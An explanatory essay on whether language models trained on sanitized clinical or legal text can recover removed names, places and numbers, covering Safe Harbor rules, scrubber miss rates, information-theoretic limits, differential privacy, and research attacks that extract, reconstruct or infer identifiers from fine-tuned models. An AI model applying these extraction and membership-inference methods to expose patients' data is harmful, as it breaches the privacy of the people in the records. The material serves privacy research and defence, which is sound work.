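# Can language models trained on sanitized data recover what sanitization removed?

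## What sanitization removes and what counts as recovery

Sanitization is the removal or replacement of information in a collection of text before anyone uses or shares it. Sanitization meant to stop a text from being tied to a person is called de-identification, and hospitals do this to clinical notes so that researchers can study them. Developers of language models sanitize training text so that the finished model will not reproduce names and addresses, or sometimes so that it will lack information about a whole subject. But a language model is a program trained on examples of text to predict missing words, so it may still recover removed content if the surrounding words point to it.

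### Five ways to sanitize one note

Consider an invented clinical note, raw and then sanitized in five ways.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Raw | Ingrid Solberg, 67, a retired harbor pilot from Duluth, came in on March 14, 2019 with chest pain. Solberg's sister will drive her home. |
| Deletion | , 67, a retired harbor pilot from , came in on with chest pain. 's sister will drive her home. |
| Typed placeholder | [NAME], 67, a retired harbor pilot from [CITY], came in on [DATE] with chest pain. [NAME]'s sister will drive her home. |
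| Consistent pseudonym | Patient-4417, 67, a retired harbor pilot from City-12, came in on Day-803 with chest pain. Patient-4417's sister will drive her home. |
| Realistic substitute | Karen Whitlock, 67, a retired harbor pilot from Denver, came in on June 2, 2016 with chest pain. Whitlock's sister will drive her home. |
| Broader category | A patient, 67, a retired harbor pilot from Minnesota, came in during 2019 with chest pain. The patient's sister will drive her home. |

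Deletion reveals the least about the removed text, although the broken grammar usually shows what type of item is missing. A typed placeholder makes the type explicit. Practice varies even between releases of the same hospital's records. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) describes how the intensive-care collection MIMIC-III uses tags that include the type of the missing item, such as "First Name 123", while its successor, MIMIC-IV, uses three underscores for every item.

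A consistent pseudonym replaces the same original everywhere, so a reader can collect everything the corpus contains about Patient-4417, for example. If the reader works out who Patient-4417 is, they can identify that person in every sentence where the pseudonym occurs. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) class both typed tags and consistent pseudonyms as weaker than a uniform [MASK] in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, because both preserve relations between pieces of personal information.

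Realistic substitutes read like ordinary prose, and a real name that sanitization missed looks like another substitute. But they also introduce falsehoods into the corpus, such as harbor pilots working in Denver. Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, filled 11.2 million masked tokens of MIMIC-III with realistic substitutes, drawing names at random in proportion to their popularity and full dates at random from 2010 to 2022. Of the five kinds of replacement, only a broader category is still true of the original value, though it is less specific.

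### Identifiers and the Safe Harbor rule

"Ingrid Solberg" is a direct identifier, a detail that singles out a person by itself. Her age, occupation and city are quasi-identifiers, which do so only in combination. The US Department of Health and Human Services cites estimates that the combination of full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for over half of US residents. With only year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code, the share falls to about 0.04%.

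Large corpora are scrubbed automatically, by software that detects identifying strings and replaces them with placeholders. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) traces the methods from dictionaries of known names and hand-written patterns to trained models and, recently, prompted chatbots. Many scrubbers use a named-entity tagger, a model trained on labeled examples to mark text as persons, places, dates and so on. Lukas and colleagues, whose own scrubber covers 21 such classes, point out that no publicly available tagger detects descriptions of someone's appearance. A tagger built for names, places and dates would likewise miss "retired harbor pilot".

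Taggers miss some identifiers, which stay in the text as residual identifiers, and remove some text that isn't an identifier. Recall is the share of true identifiers that a tagger finds, and precision is the share of its removals that were identifiers. Aghakasiri and colleagues stress that a tagger with low precision can remove clinical facts from a note.

What has to go is partly a legal matter. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law of 1996, a hospital may treat its data as de-identified by one of two routes. An expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small, or the hospital can follow the rule known as Safe Harbor and remove a fixed list of identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The regulation, in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, has 18 categories:

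- names;
- geographic units smaller than a state, except the first three ZIP digits where the area they cover has more than 20,000 people;
- all parts of dates except the year, and ages over 89;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and license numbers;
- vehicle and device identifiers;
- biometric identifiers and full-face photographs;
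- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

The year and the patient's sex, state, diagnoses and age of 67 may all stay. HHS confirms that the doctor's name may stay too. Solberg's note would lose her name, "Duluth" and "March 14" but keep the rest, so a reader could still tell that the patient was a woman and a retired harbor pilot in Minnesota in 2019. Minnesota has few harbors, so few people are likely to fit that description.

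Two provisions could in principle catch this. The last category covers unique characteristics, such as HHS's example of a patient described as the current president of the state university. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. But HHS reads "actual knowledge" narrowly, and being aware of published re-identification studies does not count. In free text, the hospital also needs to remove only what is recognizable as an identifier. HHS would let a stand-alone "Newark, NJ" stay in an intake note if nobody can tell whether it is the patient's address. Safe Harbor therefore mostly governs strings and fields. It does not limit what a reader can infer from the remaining text, and HHS says the remaining risk is very small but not zero.

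### How training teaches a model to fill gaps

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token training, used for GPT-2, the model reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next, by minimizing the sum of −log Pr(wi | w1, …, wi−1) over a text of tokens w1 to wn. Masked-token training, used for BERT and RoBERTa, hides some tokens and trains the model to predict them from the text on both sides.

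In "The patient from ___ had worked as a harbor pilot", a next-token model reaches the gap before the words that help fill it. Lukas and colleagues worked around this by placing each candidate in the gap, having the model score the complete sentence, and keeping the candidate that made the sentence most probable.

Under both objectives, a model can get a low penalty either by remembering a word or by inferring it. If "Duluth" follows, the penalty is low for a model that retained this particular note and also for one that learned where harbor pilots live. Retaining particular training text is called memorization. Developers want models to learn general patterns, but those patterns also make removed words guessable.

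A model trained on the sanitized note instead learns to predict [CITY] after "from". Landes and colleagues observed this in RoBERTa models that they trained further on MIMIC-III. When asked to fill the gap after "Delivering OB : Dr.", the model trained on placeholders produced an asterisk, which is a fragment of MIMIC's tags. The model trained on realistic substitutes produced "Jones". This makes a more plausible sentence, but it doesn't count as recovering the real doctor's name, because the training text had only randomly drawn names in such places.

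### Three cases that answer different questions

Experiments on this subject combine models and sanitized text in three ways, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

Researchers can train a model on raw text and then test it on a masked copy. Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They then masked a personal detail in a training sentence and gave the model 100 candidates, from which it picked the right one 70% of the time. This experiment tests whether a model retains its training data. It cannot show that sanitization fails, because the training data was not sanitized.

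A model may train only on sanitized text. When Lukas and colleagues scrubbed the court cases before fine-tuning, accuracy on the same test fell to 1%, the rate expected from random guessing among 100 candidates. This is the only one of the three cases that tests a model trained on sanitized data, so it bears most directly on the title question.

The 1% figure is good evidence that scrubbing prevents memorization of the scrubbed strings, but weak evidence about inference from context. The researchers dropped every test item that GPT-2 could already predict before fine-tuning, because a model that reads "Hello [MASK], I like your homepage johndoe.com" can supply the name without private data. This also removed the kind of gap that a model fills by inference. The same taggers did the scrubbing and chose the test items, so identifiers they missed stayed in the training text but were never tested.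 The models also weren't trained only on sanitized data. GPT-2 had already learned from 40 gigabytes of raw web text, and the RoBERTa models of Landes and colleagues were also first trained on general text.

Finally, an already trained model may read sanitized text that is new to it. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) gave the general-purpose model Mistral court cases in which people had masked the identifiers by hand, and had it fill in the missing spans. This kind of test shows whether the remaining text contains enough information for a capable model to recover the identifiers, which a hospital needs to know before it shares notes. It does not measure what a model would have learned from those notes in training. Charpentier and Lison also warn that the unmasked rulings are on the web, so the model may have trained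 on them, in which case the experiment would again be testing memory.

A clean comparison needs the same documents in raw and sanitized form, but hospitals seldom release the raw form. *KART* (2021) uses a common workaround. It fills the placeholders in MIMIC-III with dummy identifiers, most of them randomly generated, and draws the same documents from the filled and sanitized collections, about 100,000 in each. This works well for studying memorization but is of little use for studying inference, because a randomly generated name has no connection to the rest of the patient's note.

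### Scores, baselines and four kinds of recovery

Recovery here means accuracy above a stated baseline, which has to be the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Suppose 70% of a hospital's patients live in one city. A program that always names that city is right 70% of the time without reading any text, so a model that scores 72% has recovered very little. If the baseline were a uniform guess among six cities, it would be right only 17% of the time, and a model that had learned only which city is most common would seem to have recovered something.

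Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, predicted patients' attributes from scrubbed hospital notes and used the uniform guess as a baseline, which makes some of their accuracies look better than they are. They also report AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. AUC avoids this problem because a program that gives everyone the same answer doesn't rank any patient above another, so it gets 0.5 however common that answer is. But AUC doesn't measure how often the top guess is right.

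The strictest score for missing words is exact match, which counts a guess only if it reproduces the original tokens. "Macron" fails if the text had "President Emmanuel Macron". Charpentier and Lison add token recall to credit such answers, which they define as the share of predicted tokens that occur in the original. Without background documents, Mistral scored 0.91% on exact match in the court cases and 25.36% on token recall. Some of that overlap probably comes from generic words. For example, "the District Court" shares two of its three words with "the Supreme Court".

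The scores also measure different kinds of recovery. String recovery means restoring the removed words, such as "Duluth" for [CITY], while attribute recovery means predicting a fact about the person, whether or not the text ever stated it. A high attribute score may not show recovery, because sanitization may have left the fact in the text. Jiang and colleagues predicted sex with over 99.7% accuracy, but Safe Harbor does not remove sex, and a single "her" is enough to reveal it.

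Recovering an identity means linking the note to Ingrid Solberg, which is called re-identification. HHS names three conditions: the record must be distinctive, another source must attach names to the same details, and there must be a way to match the two. Good guesses about attributes therefore don't always lead to a name. When Jiang and colleagues used their predicted attributes to look patients up in a database, the best setting picked the right person 0.34% of the time. That is low, but it is higher than the 0.0091% their baseline reached by guessing the most common value of every attribute.

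Exact recovery of masked text can improve while re-identification gets worse. When Charpentier and Lison gave a smaller gap-filling model background documents that did not include the original ruling, exact matches rose from 0.84% to 14.32%. But the share of rulings for which the right person appeared among the top ten of 127 candidate names fell from 32.3% to 29.1%. The baseline, from masked rulings with no gaps filled, was 28.3%.

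If a developer removes every document about a subject, there is no gap in the text to fill and no single correct string to recover. A researcher has to ask the trained model questions about the subject and compare its accuracy with chance and with that of a model trained on the unfiltered text.

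## Why a removed fact can still be predictable

Removing "Duluth" from Ingrid Solberg's note leaves her occupation, state and illness. Her state limits the possible towns, and her occupation and illness are more common in some towns than in others. A removed fact stays predictable to the extent that it is statistically related to the remaining text or to anything else the model trained on. Information theory provides a measure of this relationship and an upper limit on what a model can recover.

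### What training can and cannot add

Let S be the removed fact, X′ the sanitized text, K all other training data and θ the parameters of the finished model. Before anyone looks at the data, S has several possible values s with probabilities p(s). Entropy measures the uncertainty about S in bits:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among five equally likely districts has log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing something else, Y, lowers that uncertainty:

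I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y)

Here H(S|Y) is the average uncertainty about S that remains for someone who knows Y. If S and Y are independent, the mutual information is zero.

A training run computes θ from X′ and K, with some random choices such as the order of the documents. As long as those choices have nothing to do with S,

I(S;θ) ≤ I(S;X′,K)

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. Someone who already has X′ and K could run the training themselves, so they would learn nothing new about S from θ. Someone who has only θ has at most the same information about S, and usually less. A bigger model or a longer training run can therefore get closer to the limit but cannot raise it.

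*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) applies the inequality to filtered training data, on the condition that the filter's random seed, the randomness in training and the initial parameters are all independent of the excluded data. The initial parameters are easy to overlook when a model is fine-tuned rather than trained from scratch. When Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on scrubbed court cases, K included GPT-2's original web text.

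X′ and K can also reveal more together than they do separately. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) gives the standard example. A database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and a reader knows from elsewhere that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Neither source reveals much about Gross's height, but together they give it exactly, even if Gross was never in the database. So a hospital can't work out the limit by inspecting only its own notes, because it doesn't know what K contains.

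The limit also applies when a trained model reads a sanitized note for the first time. The model can then draw only on K, which shaped its parameters, and X′, which is in its prompt.

If the excluded documents are a random draw, independent of everything the developer kept, then complete filtering leaves zero mutual information between the model and those documents. But Rosati and colleagues point out that mutual information measures dependence on those particular documents, not knowledge of their subject. A model can learn what all textbooks on a subject have in common from other sources and still have zero information about the missing books, because the shared content does not vary from one draw to the next. The independence assumption would also fail in a hospital where the same patient appears in several notes and the filter removed only some of them.

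Testing a model's answers can also miss information that someone with access to its parameters could find. Rosati and colleagues describe a model with a single parameter, trained once on a label of +1 or −1 and then only on zeros. Each zero shrinks the parameter until the model's output is close to zero whichever label it was trained on, but the parameter's sign still matches the label.

### One clue, then another

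Suppose a hospital draws its patients equally from five districts and removes the district from every note. It keeps the diagnoses, and one of them has a probability of 0.02 in the eastern district and 0.005 in each of the other four. For a patient with that diagnosis, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the eastern district as

(0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.005) = 0.004 / 0.008 = 0.5

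The best guess is now right 50% of the time, up from 20%, because the diagnosis is four times as common in the eastern district as elsewhere. Only this ratio matters, so the guess improves even though 98% of people in the district don't have the disease.

A second clue, perhaps an occupation, might also be four times as common in the eastern district. If it is independent of the diagnosis within each district, the ratios multiply. The eastern district then gets a weight of 16 against 1 for each of the other four, so its probability is 16/20, or 80%.

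| Clues in the note | Best guess is right | Entropy of the district |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2.32 bits |
| Diagnosis | 50% | 2.00 bits |
| Diagnosis and occupation | 80% | 1.12 bits |

This depends on the clues being independent. If the second clue were a drug that doctors prescribe only for this diagnosis, it would leave the best guess at 50%. Clinical notes often repeat information in this way, so a long note may contain far fewer independent clues than it appears to.

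The diagnosis makes the best guess two and a half times as likely to be right, but entropy falls by only 0.32 bits because the other half of the probability is still spread over four districts. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) uses min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely value. The diagnosis lowers min-entropy from 2.32 bits to 1.

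Averages over a whole corpus can hide this kind of exposure. Only 0.8% of the hospital's patients have the diagnosis, but for them it raises the accuracy of the best guess at the district from 20% to 50%. For everyone else, its absence barely changes the odds. Over all patients, the mutual information between the diagnosis and the district is about 0.003 bits, and the accuracy of the best guess rises only from 20% to 20.3%. An auditor who saw only those averages would probably call the diagnosis harmless.

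If a hospital assigns ten-digit record numbers at random, the rest of a patient's note doesn't help predict the number. All ten billion values are equally likely, so the entropy is 33.2 bits. No word in the note is more common with one number than with another, so every ratio in Bayes' rule is 1. The best guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right, however long the note is and however capable the model. The number is recoverable only if a copy survives, either as a residual identifier or in another document that lists it beside details from the note. If the hospital had instead issued numbers in order of registration, the year of a patient's first visit would narrow the range. Names are partly predictable, since a patient's sex and age make some first names more likely than others but rarely narrow the choice to one.

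### Two paths from a scrubbed note to a patient

Jiang and colleagues explain where such clues come from with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The patient's identity, which includes such things as address and occupation, is at the start. Arrows lead from it to three groups of facts:

- protected details that Safe Harbor removes, such as birth date and ZIP code;
- medical facts, such as a diagnosis;
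- other details, such as a hobby.

All three groups have arrows to the note. Scrubbing deletes the arrow from the protected details, but a reader can still infer the medical facts from the note, the patient's identity from those facts, and the protected details from the identity. The other details allow the same kind of inference. In the researchers' example, a scrubbed note reads that the patient "is pregnant and loves dressage". The pregnancy implies an adult woman, and the dressage suggests an affluent neighborhood. A love of dressage and a ZIP code both depend on who the patient is, so one is evidence about the other even though the first doesn't cause the second.

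Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their graph is an assumption about how notes are written. They assume that the scrubber finds every protected detail, but in practice some identifiers remain, so the deleted arrow is still partly in place. The graph also has no arrows between the three groups. Living in a polluted district can cause lung disease, for example, and an arrow from address to diagnosis would give the reader a more direct way to infer the address from the diagnosis.

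The more important limitation is that an open path makes a correlation possible but doesn't show its strength, which may be zero. For example, a random record number is a protected detail, and both paths on the diagram lead to it, but neither carries any information about it.

### Must a useful note leak?

Jiang and colleagues argue from the graph that complete privacy would require cutting every path, but that "clinical utility requires preserving the medical content that leaks it". They call the conflict structural rather than technical, which would mean that no improvement in scrubbing could resolve it.

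Their own figures provide a partial test. They predicted which part of New York City a patient came from using three versions of the patient's record, and measured the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the model read | AUC |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 0.586 |
| Scrubbed note | 0.784 |
| Raw note | 0.828 |

The diagnosis does leak information, as claimed, but not much. It accounts for 0.086 of the 0.284 by which the whole scrubbed note beats guessing. If the rest came from details like hobbies and travel plans, a hospital could delete those details, removing most of the leak while keeping its notes useful.

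Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the risk to non-sensitive details, but the comparison can't establish this. A full note also contains medications, test results and the course of the illness, all of which doctors need. It may also contain place names that the scrubber missed. So the unavoidable part of the leak is probably larger than the diagnosis alone suggests, but smaller than the total leak.

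How predictable a removed fact is also depends on the attribute. Sex was the easiest to predict, and a note about a pregnancy or a prostate would almost certainly reveal it. Location is also related to health, but more weakly. Jiang and colleagues mapped their hospital's patients by ZIP code and found large differences. The mean age ranged from 26 to 42 in the 20% of ZIP codes with the youngest patients, and from 55 to 84 in the 20% with the oldest. Average hospital stays ranged from under four days to almost nine. Some of the extremes may be due to chance, since the researchers added random noise to protect patients and included areas with as few as ten records.

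The month in which a doctor wrote the note was the hardest to predict, though predictions were still better than guessing. The graph doesn't explain why the month is predictable, because the month isn't a fact about the patient's identity. Seasonal illness is a likelier explanation.

Useful medical notes must leak some information about attributes that vary with health or care, including sex and age and, to a lesser degree, district, income and type of insurance. This does not apply to a random record number, and mostly does not apply to a telephone number or a surname. A hospital can remove these without losing anything a doctor would miss, and a model cannot recover them from the medical content alone.

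A theorem about databases may seem to support the stronger claim. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor prove that no useful release can meet this standard in general, writing that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Their proof works for almost any secret, including a random record number.

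In the proof, a helper knows the original data. The helper takes the answers that readers will learn from the release, turns them into a string of random-looking bits and uses that string to encrypt the secret. The encrypted message is useless by itself, but anyone who also has the release can learn the answers, rebuild the string and decrypt the secret.

Such a message can exist for every useful release, so nobody can promise that a release is safe regardless of what else a reader knows. But someone who already had the secret must first write the message, and Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived". The theorem shows that safety depends on K. It gives no reason to think that ordinary clinical notes reveal record numbers to an ordinary reader.

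### Learning about smokers and learning about Mary

Another problem with Dalenius's standard is that it would forbid learning anything about people in general. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork imagines a reader who believes that everyone has two left feet. The reader learns from a database that this is wrong, and so changes their belief about the feet of every person in it. It would be odd to call this a loss of privacy.

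In the 2006 paper, Dwork therefore replaced the absolute standard with a relative one. Any given disclosure should be, within a small factor, "just as likely whether or not the individual participates in the database". This is differential privacy. Formally, take any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record. A randomized procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for every set T of possible outputs,

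Pr[A(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ T]

With ε = 0.1, taking part can make no outcome more than about 11% likelier.

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, explains the idea with a parable. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurer of a smoker named Mary raises her premiums. They would have gone up whether or not her data were in the study, so the harm came from the finding, not from her participation. The finding also helps her by leading her to join a program to stop smoking. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, concede that people know more about the smoker after the study than before, but they do not count this as a leak of the smoker's information, since the study would have had the same effect without the smoker's data.

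*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), on the 2020 US census, counts an unwanted inference as a breach of privacy only if including the person's own data caused it. Researchers could apply this test by training two language models, one with Solberg's notes and one without, and prompting both for where a retired harbor pilot in Minnesota is likely to live. If both produce "Duluth" with equal confidence, the prediction comes from a pattern in the population. If the model trained on the notes is much more confident, its output discloses something about Solberg.

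A group's pattern is harder to distinguish from one person's record when the group is small. If Solberg is the only harbor pilot in the corpus, the pattern for harbor pilots is her record. Dwork and Naor show that differential privacy's factor of e^ε for one person grows to e^(cε) for a group of c people. With ε = 0.1, that is about 1.65 for a family of five and about 148 for fifty people. This growth is intentional, because the purpose of a study is to learn about large groups.

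The parable is also a weaker defense than it might seem when the data are clinical notes. Mary's insurer learned from another source that she smokes, but the words "retired harbor pilot" come from Solberg's own record, and a reader has them only because the hospital shared it. Publishing her scrubbed note cannot satisfy differential privacy for any ε, because her words would have no chance of appearing if her record were absent. A model that learns from other people's notes where harbor pilots live makes a population inference, but the hospital exposes Solberg individually by releasing a note to which someone can apply that inference.

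Population inference has critics even when the person's own data played no part in it. In the computer science paper *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang object that differential privacy assumes such inference is harmless. They argue that accurate inference can disclose private information about an individual.

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff goes further in *Predictive privacy* (2023), arguing that predicting personal information about people without their knowledge or against their will violates their privacy if it could lead to unequal treatment. In his view, it doesn't matter whether the prediction is correct or whether their own data helped train the model. He also reads the smoking example differently. A study supports a statement about smokers as a group, but applying it to a particular smoker, Alice, is a bet on a single case. He calls this step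 from group to individual the "prediction gap".

This dispute came up over the US census. Kenny and colleagues used surnames and neighborhoods to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million voters in North Carolina. Their predictions were as accurate with differentially private census data as with the older data, and they concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that the system was supposed to allow such predictions. To call them a breach, they wrote, "is to define science to be a privacy attack". They added that such a prediction isn't about the individual, because it changes when she moves across the country.

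The reply rebuts the charge that the census leaked anyone's answers. The point about moving is weaker, because a voter who doesn't move is still affected by whatever someone does based on the prediction.

Both sides agree that Mary's premiums rise whether or not she takes part in the study, but they disagree about what a privacy rule is for. Differential privacy gives her a reason to join, because staying out would not have spared her the increase. Mühlhoff is concerned with the insurer's power over her. In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, he calls the two ideas antagonists because a promise of anonymity encourages people to hand over the data needed for such predictions.

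The harm he raises is real, but sanitization is the wrong way to prevent it. Suppressing the link between smoking and cancer would also deprive Mary of the warning, whereas a law against using that link to set premiums would not. Removing names would leave the insurer's model just as accurate, because it needs only data on whether each person smoked and fell ill.

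## Whether models retain exact names and numbers

A model can produce a random record number only if that number appeared in its training text, and the same is usually true of a surname or telephone number. These identifiers can be in the training text because the scrubber missed them, or because the developer trained on raw text and scrubbed only the version outsiders see. Models trained on raw text produce far more identifiers than models trained on scrubbed text, and researchers sometimes cite the raw-text results as evidence that scrubbing fails.

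### What scrubbers miss

In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) ran Microsoft's open-source scrubber Presidio on medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details, so they knew which details it should find. The table shows the results for the medical conversations, counting an identifier as found if Presidio masked it under any label. The legal results were almost identical.

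| Type of identifier | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Person's name | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Web address | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Date or time | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Telephone number | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Location | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Email addresses have a regular format, so they are easy to detect. Locations are harder because they may be cities, street names or full addresses, and Presidio missed 38% of them. It found nearly every date, but it also masked many unrelated numbers, such as medication quantities, so only 13% of its date masks covered a real date.

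Even a recall of 99% would leave 10,000 of every million mentions of names in a corpus. Lukas and colleagues cite a recall of 97% for names and 80% for care unit numbers on clinical text, which would leave 30,000 and 200,000 per million. Hospital staff also misspell and abbreviate real names, so Presidio may do worse on real notes than on text with invented names.

If a patient's name occurs 20 times and sanitization has an independent 1% chance of missing each mention, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In practice, misses probably cluster. A tagger that mistakes the surname Young for an adjective may miss it repeatedly but catch every Solberg. Clustering exposes fewer patients but leaves more copies of each exposed name, which makes a model more likely to retain it. When Lukas and colleagues trained models on raw text, identifiers that occurred twice as often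 in the training data leaked about twice as often, and some leaked after occurring only once.

Identifiers that sanitization misses are conspicuous among placeholders. If a note has [NAME] six times and "Solberg" once, a reader can tell that "Solberg" is a real name. *Hiding in plain sight* (Carrell et al., 2013) proposed replacing every detected identifier with a realistic substitute, so that the missed ones would look like substitutes too. In a pilot test with human readers, this concealed about 90% of the missed identifiers.

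Carrell and colleagues later tested a stronger attack in *The machine giveth and the machine taketh away* (2019). The attacker marks everything that looks like an identifier in half of the released notes, trains a new tagger on those marks and runs it on the other half. The new tagger tends to miss the same kinds of identifiers as the hospital's tagger, so an identifier that it fails to mark is more likely to be real. The attacker correctly flagged 211 of 310 residual identifiers (68%), but also flagged 191 substitutes. Realistic substitutes still gave some protection, since the attacker missed about a third of the real identifiers and almost half of the flags were wrong.

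Substitute names make it harder to tell whether a name in the model's output belongs to a real patient, but they don't stop the model from retaining a real name that sanitization missed.

### Three games and one table

Lukas and colleagues measure retention with three games, each specifying what an attacker starts with and what counts as success. In all three, a developer trains a model on a set of texts D. The attacker can't see the model's parameters but can enter any text and read the probability of every possible next token.

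In the extraction game, the attacker has none of the texts. Let C be the set of distinct identifiers in D. The attacker learns how many there are and submits a set C̃ of at most that size. The score is the expected share of the real identifiers that it contains:

E[|C ∩ C̃| / |C|]

Lukas and colleagues had the model write about four million tokens from an empty prompt, and collected the identifiers in the output.

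In the reconstruction game, the attacker also has a sentence from D with one identifier c missing and any other identifiers scrubbed. The attacker submits one guess ĉ, and the score is Pr(ĉ = c). The inference game is the same except that the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes c.

The researchers also tested membership inference, deciding whether a given text was in the training data. They trained comparison models on other texts of the same kind. If a sentence was much more probable under the attacked model than under the comparison models, it had probably been in the training data.

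These are their results for GPT-2-Large after fine-tuning on the European court cases:

| Test | Trained on raw text | Trained on scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction, share of identifiers found | 23% | 0% |
| Reconstruction, accuracy | 18% | 0% |
| Inference among 100 candidates, accuracy | 70% | 1% |
| Membership inference, AUC | 0.96 | 0.82 |

The model trained on raw text could recognize many identifiers that it rarely produced unprompted. Lukas and colleagues found that their reconstruction attack often failed because the right name was never among the candidates. An attacker with a plausible list, such as a clinic's appointment book, is therefore much more dangerous than one without. A longer list helps less. Accuracy fell from 70% to 51% when the list grew to 500 candidates.

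Retention also depended on the model and the text. The smallest GPT-2 yielded 9% of the identifiers in the extraction game, and GPT-2-Large yielded 23%. In the inference game, GPT-2-Large scored 50% on emails from the energy company Enron and 28% on reviews of healthcare facilities. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the court cases and emails leaked more because they repeat identifiers in similarly structured sentences.

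Scrubbing reduced all three identifier scores to zero or chance. But the model still retained much of the wording around the missing identifiers, as indicated by its membership AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.5 under differentially private training. Someone who already has a scrubbed sentence can often tell whether the model trained on it, but can't use the model to fill in the name.

The zeros have a weakness: the same tagger did both the scrubbing and the scoring, so it would never count a name that it missed everywhere. The extraction score isn't entirely circular, though, because it could in principle include a name that the tagger caught in one sentence and missed in another.

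A rough calculation suggests how much leakage the table may be missing. If 3% of name mentions survive scrubbing, and leakage is proportional to the number of mentions, an attacker might extract about 3% of 23%, or 0.7% of the names. In a corpus with 100,000 patients, that would be 700 people. The true figure could be lower, because a model trained mostly on placeholders will often write a placeholder where a name would go. It could also be higher if the missed mentions cluster. Measuring it would require a corpus with every identifier marked by hand. Lukas and colleagues looked for one, but the best available had only 1,268 court cases, too few for their differentially private training.

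### Claims that scrubbed training data still leaks

The table gives 0% for reconstruction from the scrubbed model, but some later papers describe these results as if that model had leaked. In *EL-MIA*, Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2025) write that Lukas and colleagues demonstrated the reconstruction of identifiers "even when models are trained on scrubbed data".

The mistake may come from the paper's abstract, where Lukas and colleagues warn that scrubbing reduces the risk of leakage but does not prevent it. They infer this because taggers miss some identifiers and models trained on raw text leak identifiers. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't come from testing a model trained on scrubbed text. *EL-MIA* can't provide that test either, because its models were trained on sentences that still contained the personal details.

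Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *R.R* that "scrubbed training data is not safe", but they fine-tuned their models on raw text and scrubbed only the attacker's copy.

One experiment shows that releasing a masked copy of a corpus is dangerous when a model trained on the raw version is also available. The researchers fine-tuned four models, with up to about eight billion parameters, on court cases, Enron emails and a set of synthetic texts. They then gave each model the masked text, had it write out a complete version, and ranked the identifiers it supplied. The top guess was right between 11% and 33% of the time, depending on the model and the text, which was roughly twice the accuracy of earlier attacks on the same models.

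Some of this may be guessing rather than memory. The attack did better on locations than on people's names, and Meng and colleagues suggest this is because there are fewer places than names and big cities are easy to guess. They compared their attack with other attacks rather than with a model that had never trained on the texts, so their accuracy figures include good guesses as well as retained identifiers.

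Two studies from May 2026 include the missing comparison. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on their medical and legal conversations. In the setting most favorable to the attacker, the attacker had the complete conversation with the personal details removed. They measured how often the right answer was among the attacker's top five guesses before and after fine-tuning. To limit lucky guesses, they left out patients from New York and Los Angeles, which the model named for almost every prompt even before fine-tuning.

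In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) tested two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Such models start from masked text and can fill gaps in any order, using the words on both sides. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned both models on 10,000 Enron emails, then masked only the email addresses or telephone numbers and had the models restore them exactly.

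| Study and model | Missing item | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furukawa and Oprea, Qwen2.5-7B (top five guesses) | City | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| | Email address | 0.7% | 7.4% |
| | Date of birth | 0% | 0.3% |
| Wang and Asokan, LLaDA-8B (exact match) | Email address | 1.4% | 40.5% |
| | Telephone number | 0.3% | 28.9% |
| Wang and Asokan, Dream-7B (exact match) | Email address | 2.1% | 10.8% |
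| | Telephone number | 0.1% | 35.8% |

Telephone numbers are the clearest evidence of memory, since their digits are hard to infer from the rest of an email. Both diffusion models almost never restored a number correctly before training, but restored about a third afterward. However, masking each token separately reveals how many tokens are missing, which a single [MASK] for the whole number would not do.

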